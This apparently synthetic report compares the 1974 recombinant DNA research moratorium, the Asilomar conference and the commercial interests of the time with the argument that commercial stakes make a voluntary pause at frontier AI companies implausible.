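# Commercial Stakes and Voluntary Restraint: Recombinant DNA in the 1970s and Frontier AI Today

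## The 1974 research moratorium and the argument that money now prevents another

In July 1974 eleven molecular biologists at American universities and research institutes asked colleagues throughout the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. No law required it, but the field complied. People often cite the episode when discussing whether the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could voluntarily hold back. One common answer is that commercial pressure prevents the companies from showing the restraint the biologists did. Most of the biologists worked at universities on public grants, before a gene-splicing industry existed, whereas a few companies build today's most capable AI systems, with hundreds of billions of dollars invested and backers who expect growth.

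### What the biologists put off, and for how long

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses enzymes to cut DNA molecules at particular points, joins pieces from two sources, and puts the result into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA as it multiplies. The foreign DNA is often carried by a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the bacterium's chromosome. The technique promised answers to basic questions about genes, and *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) points out that it also promised drugs such as insulin from engineered bacteria.

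Some strains of *Escherichia coli*, the usual host, live in the human gut, and biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus or genes for antibiotic resistance might escape the laboratory and spread among people. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the group of eleven, also recalled fears of new kinds of plague and irreversible changes to the environment.

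Berg had already chosen to hold back once. His laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and an obvious next step was to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reports that Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object. Berg consulted other colleagues. His group built the hybrid molecule in 1972, but he decided not to put it into bacteria. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, records that this decision was well known in the field.

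The problem spread beyond one laboratory in 1973. At the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids that year, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described methods that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited and, almost at once, worried. They voted to write to the president of the US National Academy of Sciences and ask for a committee to study the hazards. The conference's two chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, published the letter in *Science*. The Academy formed a committee in response under Berg, whose own letter appeared in *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's *Proceedings* in July 1974.

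The Berg committee asked scientists to defer only two types of experiment, a narrower request than the word "moratorium" suggests. The first was building new plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself independently. The committee asked researchers only to weigh carefully any plans for a third, larger group of experiments, which joined animal DNA to bacterial plasmids or to the DNA of bacterial viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could go on. Grace counts three delayed types, but the wording of the letter, which Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006) reprints, supports two.

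The request was also temporary, lasting until researchers had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The committee proposed an international meeting early the following year, and it asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to write guidelines. It conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that deferral would delay, or possibly prevent, some worthwhile experiments.

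Grace finds that other scientists universally observed the moratorium, although the organisers had not been confident they would and some eminent colleagues disagreed with it. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon changed his mind.

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and drew about 150 people, mostly scientists but also lawyers and journalists. The conference ended the moratorium. Its participants recommended that work resume under safety precautions matched to the estimated hazard of each kind of experiment. These ranged from the design of the laboratory to the use of weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside it. The participants also named some experiments that nobody should attempt yet. Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter,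 voted against the organisers' document. NIH's new advisory committee recommended using the Asilomar proposals as interim rules, and in June 1976 NIH issued its own Guidelines, which were binding on the researchers it funded but voluntary for companies.

From the Berg letter to the vote at Asilomar the moratorium had lasted about seven months.

### What "an Asilomar-style pause" can mean for AI

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. Training is the long computation, on very large numbers of specialised chips, that gives a model its abilities. Release comes afterwards, when the company lets customers use the model. The two stages give a company more than one way to hold back, and people who call for an "Asilomar" for AI can have any of four things in mind:

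- A company delays a release. It has trained the model already and keeps it from customers while it runs tests or tightens security.
- A company stops a training run, or declines to start one, whatever its competitors do.
- Several competitors stop the same activity at once, each on condition that the others do. This is a joint pause.
- Companies accept safety rules and carry on working within them.

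The 1970s offer a rough counterpart for most of these. In the SV40 case, Berg's laboratory stopped by itself. The 1974 letter was close to a joint pause, since its signatories promised to defer the experiments and asked everyone else to do the same. The Asilomar meeting ended that pause by producing safety rules under which the work resumed, so "Asilomar-style pause" is a slightly odd phrase. A delayed release has no close counterpart, because a university laboratory in 1974 had no finished product to withhold from customers.

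The differences matter because each form of restraint requires giving up something different. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that a halt to more powerful models would leave existing ones on sale, and businesses could keep finding new uses for them. Her main example also shows how easily one company can show restraint at one stage and none at the next. In 2026 OpenAI found that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking and suspended its biggest training run for a few weeks. It then released Astra although, on Rodriguez's account, outside testers had told the company that they could not tell whether the model was safe.

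In this report, "pause" on its own means a temporary stop to a stated activity, not the adoption of safety rules. The activity most in dispute is training models more capable than today's.

### The argument from commercial stakes

Set out in steps, the case against a voluntary pause runs as follows.

1. The restraint of 1974 held because little money was at stake.
2. Frontier AI companies have very large commercial stakes: they would put revenue, market position, their ability to meet commitments and their valuations at risk by holding back.
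3. Stakes of that size make pausing too costly for any one company.
4. The companies cannot escape this difficulty by agreeing to pause together.

Therefore a voluntary pause in frontier AI is implausible.

The premise about 1974 is causal. The argument needs the biologists to have kept their moratorium because they had little money at stake, and both facts could be true without one explaining the other. The conclusion would follow from the other three premises even if the history were wrong, but the history answers an obvious objection, that scientists have voluntarily paused research before. If they kept the moratorium because little money was at stake, the one famous precedent does not apply to companies.

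The third premise concerns a company acting alone. By itself it establishes little, since almost nobody expects one company to stop for long while its competitors carry on. Without the fourth premise, which rules out the companies finding a way to stop at the same time, someone could accept the first three and still think a pause likely. The conclusion is about likelihood, so anyone who defends it can accept that companies sometimes delay a product, or that they might stop if a government made them.

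### Who makes the argument, and which part of it

The full argument combines claims made by different people. Most of those associated with it have defended one or two of its steps, often when discussing a different technology.

Martin Rees, the British astronomer who was then president of the Royal Society, made an early and much-quoted version of the argument about money. In a lecture at the Hay literary festival, he cited the biologists' self-restraint as a precedent but said that a voluntary moratorium would now be harder to achieve. Rees (2006), in *DARK MATERIAL*, gives two reasons: the academic community had become far larger, and competition, "enhanced by commercial pressures", had become more intense. He added that restraint in one country would not be enough, because the most dynamic researchers and companies would move to a more permissive one, as he thought was already happening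 with stem cells. Rees is more pessimistic in *EXISTENTIAL RISKS*, a later conference paper, which calls similar self-regulation "far less likely" and lists three changes since the 1970s: the research community is larger, more international and far more subject to commercial influence.

Rees was talking about science in general on the first occasion and about biology on the second, and commerce is only one item on his lists. The growth and spread of the research community would make a moratorium harder to arrange even if nobody stood to profit from the work. He supports the view that commercial pressure weakens voluntary restraint, but he does not say that it is the main obstacle, let alone a decisive one. In the 2006 lecture he called the belief that commercial and political pressures leave nothing for anyone to do "exceedingly dangerous", whether or not it is true, because it discourages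 people from trying.

Rees also contrasted two British debates when speaking to the NZ Herald. He thought the one over genetically modified crops went wrong because it turned too early into a fight between commercial interests and environmentalists. The one over stem cells went better, in his view, because scientists talked to members of parliament and opinion formers before commercial interests became involved. He was discussing regulation and public debate, not proposing a moratorium, but his point extends easily to one. If he is right, the amount of money matters less than whether rules are in place before investors arrive, and the biologists of 1974 benefited from acting early, whether through luck or good sense.

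The journalist Michael Rogers, who reported from the Asilomar conference in 1975, draws a different contrast. In March 2023 a group of AI researchers and well-known technologists published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments". Rogers compared it with the Berg letter in an article first published by the Los Angeles Times as *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023). In the version on his own site, *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI* (Rogers, 2023), he argues that AI is the harder case because much of the research happens in private companies, "none as easily regulated as academic institutions". Any organisation that takes US federal research money must follow the descendants of the Asilomar rules, but that condition doesn't apply to a company funded by its customers and investors.

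Rogers's point is about who can make a university laboratory or a company stop, whereas the third premise is about what each would lose by stopping. He had in mind hundreds of companies, from tiny start-ups to multinationals, and it is unclear how much of his worry applies to the few that train frontier models. He also thought the biologists had something to lose. He remembers the sessions at Asilomar as contentious, with careers and work in progress potentially at stake and an unspoken fear that Congress would write harsher rules if the scientists did not write their own.

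By October 2026, some of the people calling for a slowdown were the heads of AI companies. *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026), a column in El Español, welcomed a proposal from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI to slow AI development, but thought the resemblance to Asilomar weak. In the 1970s, a national academy and scientists who knew the biology well played the leading parts. In AI, according to the column, very rich businessmen are giving the warnings, about techniques that only their own companies know and master, and business and geopolitics dominate the technology's development. The column does not call a pause impossible, but it states a strong version of the second premise and adds the concern that outsiders may be unable to check what the companies say about their own risks.

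Rodriguez gives the plainest recent statement of the argument that large commercial stakes lead to inaction. She argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and the best researchers. Even if all the companies agreed that a slowdown would make AI safer, none would want to go first. She points out that OpenAI added a version of this reasoning to its safety framework in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

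### The case that companies could do what the biologists did

One can accept nearly all of Rodriguez's description and draw a more hopeful moral. In October 2026 Planet Money, the economics programme of the American public radio network NPR, took up the same comparison. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, treats the AI race as a collective action problem, a situation in which everyone might be better off if all held back but nobody wants to do so alone. No company wants to slow down unless every company does, for fear of being left behind. On the programme's telling the biologists faced a similar conundrum and solved it. (It credits the Asilomar conference with the pause, though the pause began with the Berg letter and the conference ended it.)

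The history gives this reading some support. Fredrickson describes molecular biologists in the early 1970s as highly competitive and more worried about keeping their edge in the hunt for discoveries than about germs. A laboratory that put off an experiment risked another laboratory publishing it first. Cheating would not have been difficult either, because, as Grace explains, the new techniques had suddenly put risky organisms within reach of almost anyone who wanted to make them. Yet the deferral held, although there was no treaty and the letter itself set no penalty. It presumably helped that some of the people asking for restraint were among those best placed to do the experiments. Boyer and Cohen, who had worked together on the new methods, both signed the letter.

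Someone who takes this view could add that a pause would in some ways be easier to arrange in AI than it was in biology in 1974. Only a few companies train frontier models, so far fewer parties would have to agree. And if the heads of several of those companies already say they would prefer a slower pace, nobody has to persuade them that the risk deserves attention.

The dispute therefore depends largely on the fourth premise. Rodriguez explains why no company wants to stop first, but this does not show that several could not stop together. The Planet Money comparison applies only if a company would be willing to hold back once it was confident that its rivals were doing the same. If it would rather take their customers while they waited, a promise to pause would achieve very little without a way to check and enforce it.

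The biologists and today's AI companies may also differ in what they stood to lose from a pause. The biologists risked losing priority, the credit for publishing a discovery first, and an agreement that held everyone back would protect most of that. An AI company in a joint pause might keep its position relative to competitors and still lose revenue it had promised to lenders or investors. The size of this difference depends partly on how free of commercial interests the biologists were in 1974.

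## Who paid for recombinant DNA research in 1974–75, and who hoped to profit

Public money paid for most of the academic work on recombinant DNA, and industry scientists played only a small part in the Asilomar conference. But commercial interest had begun. During the moratorium, Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique, and Boyer, who had signed the Berg letter, was already thinking about making hormones in bacteria.

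### Grants, and the power to withhold them

David Baltimore, a virologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), served on Berg's committee and opened the Asilomar conference. Forty years later, he told Grace that NIH had provided "upward of 90%" of research money at the time. He was recalling the figure from memory, so it needs checking.

Older national figures allow a rough comparison with Baltimore's 90%. The National Academy of Sciences put American spending on life-science research at $2,264 million in fiscal year 1967. Industry supplied 30% of that, foundations and other private grant-givers 4.1%, universities' own resources 1.2%, and state and local governments 0.3%, which leaves about 64% for the federal government and any other source. If industry is excluded, because it presumably spent mostly on its own laboratories, that share rises to about 92%. This is close to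 Baltimore's figure, but NIH was only one of several federal agencies that paid for biology, so his 90% probably describes federal support for academic biologists better than NIH support alone. Molecular biologists, however, may have depended on NIH more than most.

A separate figure for recombinant DNA is hard to calculate because NIH apparently had no routine way to identify such projects during the moratorium. In November 1976, NIH told applicants that it was still revising its forms to add a box showing whether a proposal involved the technique (NIH 1976).

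The funding of particular projects is clearer. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Berg applied to the American Cancer Society, a charity, in 1970 for a grant to develop a way of joining DNA in the test tube. An NIH grant helped Cohen and Boyer develop their method. NIH was also the main sponsor of the Asilomar conference, and Fredrickson notes that its grants reached some leading laboratories in Europe.

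Scientists funded this way lost little by delaying an experiment. Their grants paid for salaries and equipment whether or not a particular experiment went ahead, and a university laboratory had no customers waiting and no investors to repay. A scientist who put off one project could usually work on another. Janet Mertz, the graduate student in Berg's laboratory whose plan to put SV40 DNA into bacteria had alarmed Pollack, dropped the plan and studied the virus by other means. Within a year she had found a much easier way to join DNA.

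Safety rules threatened research budgets more than a short pause did. At an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour virus hazards, in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale complained that precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the effort to control cancer. He suggested that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that research would save. Watson replied that he could not accept the deaths so easily, since they might include people with no connection to the work. He wanted the National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, either to pay for safety or to declare the viruses harmless.

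Dependence on one large funder could also favour restraint because the funder could refuse money to anyone who broke the rules. Baltimore thought this explained why scientists kept to the Asilomar rules. NIH had "significant leverage", he said, and two private funders, the American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, agreed to follow its lead.

But this cannot fully explain the moratorium. As Grace points out, scientists kept to it even though no funder enforced it. NIH's new advisory committee first met on 28 February 1975, the day after the conference voted to end the pause.

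The threat might have worked even if no one stated it. The Berg letter had asked for NIH guidelines, so biologists could guess that NIH might attach conditions to grants. NIH also relied on scientists in the same field to judge applications, so anyone who defied the moratorium would later need the support of colleagues who had kept it. Funding and reputation could plausibly have reinforced each other in this way, but this is conjecture.

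An earlier episode suggests that public funding and peer pressure did not always produce restraint. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at NIH, studied hybrids of SV40 and a human respiratory virus, and feared that some might be dangerous. In 1971 Watson confronted him at a meeting and listed ways of forcing him to share his samples. NIH later backed a rule that outside scientists could receive such viruses only if they signed a memorandum of understanding. Fredrickson reports that a number of recipients did not keep to the agreement. These recipients worked in much the same world of grants and academic rivalry as the scientists who observed the moratorium, so having little money at stake evidently did not guarantee good behaviour.

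### Industry at Asilomar

A handful of company scientists attended the 1975 conference. Berg told Grace that Eli Lilly took part because it was the main producer of insulin and recombinant DNA might offer a new way to make it, but the participant list that Fredrickson prints includes nobody from Lilly. Berg may have misremembered, or the list may be incomplete.

The attendance list includes one scientist each from the Merck Institute, General Electric, the British research division of the drug company G.D. Searle, and Gruppo Lepetit of Milan. Two more came from the Roche Institute of Molecular Biology, which the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche supported. These six were a small minority of the roughly 150 people present, but one of them, Aaron Shatkin of the Roche Institute, led the working group on animal viruses. The organisers had invited everyone as an individual expert, not as an organisation's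 representative.

They also kept commercial applications out of the discussion. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whom Grace quotes, later criticised them for this, arguing that it limited the conference as a way of making policy. But there may have been no formal ban on discussing commerce. In Yi's account of the opening session, Baltimore ruled out only the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers had also asked speakers to say less about benefits and concentrate on hazards, which left little room to discuss products. Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the possibility of making money "merely hovered in the air".

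Some participants nevertheless understood that possibility well. Peter Lobban, a graduate student in Berg's department at Stanford, had proposed in 1969 that bacteria carrying foreign genes could mass-produce human hormones. By the time of the Berg letter, an experiment had made his idea look practical.

### Frog genes and the Stanford patent

In 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's graduate students, worked with Cohen and Boyer to put frog DNA into *E. coli*. Boyer supplied EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends of any two pieces will stick together. Cohen supplied a plasmid, and Morrow supplied purified DNA from the frog *Xenopus*. Morrow expected this DNA to raise fewer safety concerns than the tumour-virus genes Mertz had planned to use.

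The bacteria copied the frog DNA and transcribed it into RNA, which carries a gene's instructions for use in the cell. Each colony contained copies of one piece of the original DNA, so a scientist could pick out a piece and grow more of it. Cohen and Boyer's earlier experiment had joined DNA from closely related bacteria. Yi argues that Morrow's result did more than that experiment to persuade people that bacteria could be used to make drugs.

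The same experiment increased the fear that led to the moratorium. If bacteria could copy and read the genes of a frog, they might do the same with genes for toxins or cancer. Berg's committee discussed the result at MIT in April 1974. Baltimore, who learned of it through the committee, told Victor McElheny of the *New York Times* about it. McElheny's article in May described bacteria growing large supplies of insulin for diabetics. The Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg predicted that the technique might transform how the pharmaceutical industry made insulin and antibiotics.

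Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and saw a chance to earn money for the university. Berg had reservations about patenting academic work. Cohen hesitated too, until Reimers persuaded him that universities should not leave all the financial benefit of basic research to private industry. The patent and the moratorium then moved forward side by side:

| Date | Event |
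|---|---|
| November 1973 | Cohen, Boyer and colleagues publish their first paper on the method |
| 24 June 1974 | Cohen submits a description of the invention to Stanford's licensing office |
| 18 July 1974 | The Berg committee releases its letter, which Cohen and Boyer have signed |
| November 1974 | Stanford applies for a patent |
| 27 February 1975 | The Asilomar conference ends the moratorium |
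| 31 March 1975 | The US patent office accepts most of the claims on the process in an initial decision |

Stanford applied for the patent about four months into the moratorium and three months before the conference, close to a legal deadline. American law gave inventors one year after publishing their results to apply, as NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) explains, but a number of other countries required an application before publication, so Cohen and Boyer had already lost the chance of valid patents there. They would probably have applied before publishing if they had planned from the start to profit from the method, so it seems likely that the commercial interest came after the main research.

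The grants that gave NIH power over researchers did not rule out a patent. NIH confirmed that the invention came from work on one of its grants, but Stanford had an agreement with NIH's parent department that gave the university first option to own such inventions. Similar agreements were already bringing in private money. Licences on patent applications that universities and other non-profit institutions had filed under these agreements between 1969 and autumn 1974, across all fields, had led to commitments of about $24 million to develop the inventions.

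The patent application caused trouble among the scientists before it earned any money. Stanford's lawyer asked Cohen and Boyer's co-authors on the relevant papers to sign away any claim to be inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling, a co-author on the first paper, refused. In January 1975 Morrow wrote to Cohen and Boyer to ask how they could patent methods that NIH had mainly paid for, and insisted that the patent not restrict other scientists' research. Helling thought that even a narrow list of inventors should include Morrow, Mertz and Ronald Davis, who had worked with Mertz on joining DNA. Cohen replied to the lawyer that Stanford had taken the initiative and that he would gain nothing personally.

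Reimers discussed the problem with Stanford biochemists in February, shortly before the conference. They worried about how other scientists would see a university that sought a patent while advising everyone else to "go slow". The options included giving the invention to the Research Corporation, an outside body, or abandoning the application, but Stanford went ahead with the application.

Cobb writes that Berg was horrified to discover the patent a few weeks before the Asilomar conference, although Stanford had only applied for one by then. Reimers seems to have raised patenting with Berg the previous year, so Berg may have been surprised only that the university had actually applied. Cobb thinks that if the news had spread, the biologists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich quickly. Most people at Asilomar apparently did not know about the application.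 Helling asked Cohen about it there, and Cohen refused to discuss it.

Stanford's patent application did not break the moratorium. It rested on experiments that Cohen, Boyer and their colleagues had already finished, and the university could pursue it without doing any of the deferred work. Stanford therefore did not have to choose between its new financial interest in recombinant DNA and the pause. The application does show that the field was more commercial than its reputation suggests. It also suggests another way money could weaken voluntary restraint. Even scientists with nothing to sell might have refused to cooperate if they suspected that the people asking them to stop were seeking a private advantage.

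### Genentech and Cetus

Yi reports that Boyer had considered using gene cloning to make hormones, including human insulin, as early as 1974, before the moratorium ended and possibly before it began. The patent office's favourable decision in March 1975 encouraged him, and in April 1976 he and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech. By the middle of that year, the venture capital firm Kleiner-Perkins had invested $100,000, which paid for work on the insulin gene in Boyer's university laboratory.

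Cohen did not join them. He was busy opposing laws to control recombinant DNA research and was reluctant to damage his credibility through direct involvement in a business. Instead, he served as a scientific adviser to Cetus, a young biotechnology company in Berkeley. Cetus was therefore linked to a signatory of the Berg letter, but Yi gives the company no role in the moratorium.

The size of these ventures matters when judging what the biologists gave up. In 1974 Boyer had an idea for a product but no company, and even in 1976 Genentech had very little money. A seven-month delay might have postponed a future business, but it could not have caused an existing one to miss its sales targets or default on a loan.

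### What the scientists could lose

Fredrickson calls priority the chief personal reward of research, and Berg's earlier decision to hold back alone had shown how much of it a scientist could lose through restraint. By June 1972 Mertz had used her new method to make hybrids of SV40 and plasmid DNA that could in theory multiply in bacteria. When someone at a meeting that August asked whether she had tried it, she said she had destroyed the material because of the possible hazard. The following spring, Cohen and Boyer showed that bacteria could copy DNA joined in the test tube, and Morrow's frog experiment followed.

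Berg knew nothing of Morrow's collaboration with Cohen and Boyer until it was complete, and he was upset that his laboratory had lost priority in gene cloning. Mertz, who was also uneasy about genetic engineering itself, had given up a real chance to be the first to demonstrate it. Neither she nor Morrow became a legal inventor of the technique. Yi concludes that the suspension of work on tumour viruses had unintentionally given Cohen and Boyer an opening.

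More scientists made sacrifices under the 1974 moratorium, though not equally. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, sent a 16-page reply to the signers of the Berg letter and promised to stop experiments he was already doing. Scientists had prizes as well as publications to think about. By Fredrickson's count, molecular geneticists had won Nobel Prizes in six of the twelve years from 1958 to 1969. The short pause seems to have done little harm to the leaders' prospects. Baltimore won a Nobel Prize later in 1975, and Berg won one in 1980.

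The committee had also tried not to ask for too much. Baltimore told Krimsky that its members made only a mild request about joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids because the arguments were less obvious and a stronger demand would have made the letter harder to accept. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own research had been affected. Everyone complied, perhaps partly because most of them had to give up so little.

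Self-interest could also favour restraint. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, finds that by 1973 researchers broadly agreed they would keep public confidence only if they accepted some explicit government regulation of laboratory safety. They wanted to shape those rules themselves. When Baltimore opened the Asilomar conference, he reminded the audience that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

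Fear of liability added to the pressure near the end of the conference. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, had heard about the meeting and asked Berg if he could speak. On the last evening, he explained that if an experiment injured someone, a court could find the researchers negligent or apply strict liability, under which a person can owe damages without having been careless. He also suggested that the US secretary of labor might have authority over laboratory safety. The scientists were used to rules that NIH had largely let researchers write, and few had known that labor inspectors might become involved.

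Dworkin later said that his talk frightened the scientists, though lawyers would have found it elementary. Berg described the evening as the turning point of the meeting. People who had been inclined to carry on as before now felt they could not leave without recommending something, and the next morning they voted for the safety rules. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the conference, was disturbed that his colleagues seemed to worry more about lawsuits than about the people who might get cancer.

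The talk cannot explain why scientists had kept the moratorium for the previous seven months. But the prospect of paying damages made the biologists more cautious, which suggests that money does not always work against restraint.

### Did the pause hold because little money was at stake?

Apart from the Stanford patent and Boyer's hopes for insulin, the biologists had little money at stake. It is much less certain that this is why the pause held. The lack of commercial pressure probably helped, because a laboratory could stop one line of work without risking its survival. In a 2008 article that Grace quotes, Berg advised publicly funded scientists to agree on rules with the public early, because it would be too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. Yet the biologists had other strong reasons to carry on, and some scientists in the same position had ignored the agreement about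 Lewis's viruses. The narrow request, the short delay, the standing of those who signed the letter and the fear of outside regulation could all have contributed, and the record does not show how much each one mattered.

The events of 1974–75 support at most a weaker version of the premise, that low commercial stakes made restraint easier but did not produce it by themselves. They do not show whether larger stakes would have defeated it. The moratorium ended fourteen months before Boyer and Swanson founded Genentech, so nobody had to choose between keeping the pause and keeping a company in business.

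## How restraint fared once biotechnology companies existed, 1976–82

NIH issued its Guidelines on 23 June 1976, about two months after Boyer and Swanson founded Genentech. For the next six years, many of the same scientists used the same technique under safety rules, but now they also had investors, patents and a drug market to consider. This period is the closest the field comes to a test of how money affects restraint, although NIH's Guidelines only asked companies to take precautions, never to halt the work altogether.

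### Rules that did not bind companies

The Guidelines kept Asilomar's approach of matching containment to estimated hazard and still prohibited a few experiments. They set four levels of laboratory containment, and NIH had to certify each plasmid before its grant-holders could use it.

Other federal agencies agreed to impose the same rules on the research they funded. Companies spending their own money did not have to follow them. Judith Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, that most industries decided to comply anyway.

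Maxine Singer, who had co-signed the 1973 letter that led to Berg's committee, thought closing this gap was urgent. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) includes a talk in which she called the threat of losing grants "a powerful sanction". She said some university scientists had willingly destroyed material they had made under the Asilomar rules because the stricter Guidelines prohibited it. NIH had no comparable sanction against companies, and she wanted someone else to enforce the rules on them.

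Voluntary agreement was already weakening among the academics. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson describes his decision as NIH's director in the spring of 1976 to issue the Guidelines before completing an environmental impact statement, which could take years. Lawyers had warned that this might break environmental law, but he judged that he could not wait, partly because the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". Genentech barely existed then and few other firms used the technique, so commercial pressure can hardly explain this weakening. It seems more likely that a purely voluntary arrangement among competitive researchers could hold for about a year.

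### Why Congress did not extend the rules

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Ford to extend the Guidelines to all federal and private research. Members of Congress began introducing bills in February 1977, and that spring a committee of federal agencies concluded that covering all research would take a new law. Fredrickson counted twelve bills in 1977 and 1978, but Teichmann's *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research* (1983) reports sixteen in 1977 alone. Some would have licensed researchers and laboratories. At least one would have stopped all recombinant DNA research until someone had assessed the risks.

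Two of the bills, one in each chamber, got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A much milder bill followed in January 1980. It would only have required companies and others not covered by the Guidelines to notify the government of their genetic engineering work, but Congress did not act on it either.

In an interview that Grace quotes, Berg recalled a senator calling recombinant DNA research the most dangerous ever undertaken in the country, and said that the founding of Genentech and its first sale of shares "obliterated the concerns". Once people could see an industry coming, he said, a prohibition looked like "shooting yourself in the foot".

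The dates don't fit Berg's recollection very well. Genentech had existed for ten months when Senator Dale Bumpers introduced the first of the bills in February 1977, and it did not sell shares to the public until October 1980. According to Fredrickson, the legislators' enthusiasm had cooled during 1977 and 1978. Berg may have merged events from several years into one memory.

A looser version of his claim is more plausible. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for a US bioethics commission, Cook-Deegan argues that the bills lost momentum partly because the first successes in gene cloning shifted some attention from possible risks to obvious benefits. Scientists announced the cloning of a rat insulin gene in May 1977, while the committees were at work. Cook-Deegan also notes that scientists increasingly agreed an accidental disaster was unlikely, that some showed bacteria already exchange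 genes in nature, that NIH's own system had begun to operate, and that scientists lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology.

Teichmann adds drug manufacturers and patent lawyers to the lobby against the bills. He says the lawyers hoped to profit from a Supreme Court decision allowing patents on living things, but the court did not decide that case until June 1980, long after the main bills had failed. The manufacturers' lobbying is better evidence that commerce mattered, although academic scientists, who had little to sell, also opposed the bills.

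Commercial prospects may have helped to defeat the legislation by making the government less willing to impose restraint, but that does not show that they made companies less willing to restrain themselves.

### Did companies behave better than universities?

Berg told Grace that industry conformed to the Guidelines more than almost any academic centre did. Companies had their plants and laboratories in the middle of communities, and he thought neighbours would have picketed a firm and closed it down if they learned it was evading the rules. He also said that a company could afford the most secure facilities anyone could design, whereas a university might manage only a few changes to an existing laboratory.

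Baltimore said that everyone in industry obeyed every recommendation from NIH's advisory committee, under threat of bad publicity and out of respect for the committee's expertise. Unlike Berg, he did not say that companies did better than universities. Grace's report adopts Berg's comparison in its main text, but Berg's interview is the only evidence it gives.

Both men were speaking about forty years later, and both had helped create the system whose success they described. Berg at least had some direct knowledge of industry, because his department ran a programme to teach company scientists the new methods.

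People writing at the time, who had less reason to defend the system, were more guarded. Judith Johnson wrote that "most" companies complied. Teichmann, citing a 1978 Senate committee report, wrote that the few private firms in the field had "in large part" kept to the Guidelines. Neither compared companies with universities. Both accounts support Berg and Baltimore's main point that companies generally complied without a legal duty, but unlike Baltimore's "everyone", they allow for exceptions.

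The known violations do not show whether companies followed the Guidelines as closely as universities did. Cook-Deegan counts two breaches, both by university scientists, but his count covers only federally funded research. A company could not violate rules that did not bind it, and outsiders were less likely to find out if it ignored them. In 1977, for example, an environmental group used a freedom of information request to discover that NIH held no formal agreement covering Charles Thomas's experiments at Harvard Medical School. NIH froze his recombinant DNA grants for five months before investigators cleared him of breaking the rules. If a company had never applied to NIH, a missing agreement would not have stood out in the agency's files.

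Companies also had fewer chances to misbehave. Berg recalled that nobody in commercial laboratories knew how to use the technique when it appeared, and that most corporate laboratories still had no one working on it five or even ten years later. His point about money fits a large drug company such as Eli Lilly much better than Genentech, which started with very little.

Compliance was not entirely voluntary. Some states and cities passed ordinances on recombinant DNA research. When NIH revised the Guidelines in December 1978, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other regulators to use their existing powers to extend the rules to private research. A company that hoped to sell a drug would need the FDA's approval, so it had good reason to follow the government's safety rules from the start.

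Companies that submitted work to NIH's advisory committee risked revealing trade secrets to their competitors. Fredrickson admitted that NIH had only a limited ability to protect those secrets. This risk makes voluntary submission more impressive than buying better equipment, but it also gave firms a reason to tell the committee as little as they could.

### The insulin race and the breach in San Francisco

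The best-documented conflict between money and safety rules took place in a university. By early 1977 several groups were trying to clone the insulin gene. The Institute of Medicine's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) names three key groups, at Harvard, the City of Hope medical centre in California, and the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Cook-Deegan describes scientists working around the clock as they neared a result, while NIH's advisory committee met once a quarter.

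At the start of the year, NIH had certified only two plasmids for experiments with mammalian DNA. The UCSF group wanted to use another, pBR322, which Francisco Bolivar and Raymond Rodriguez had built in Boyer's laboratory. It made cloning much easier, and its designers expected it to be less likely than other plasmids to spread between bacteria.

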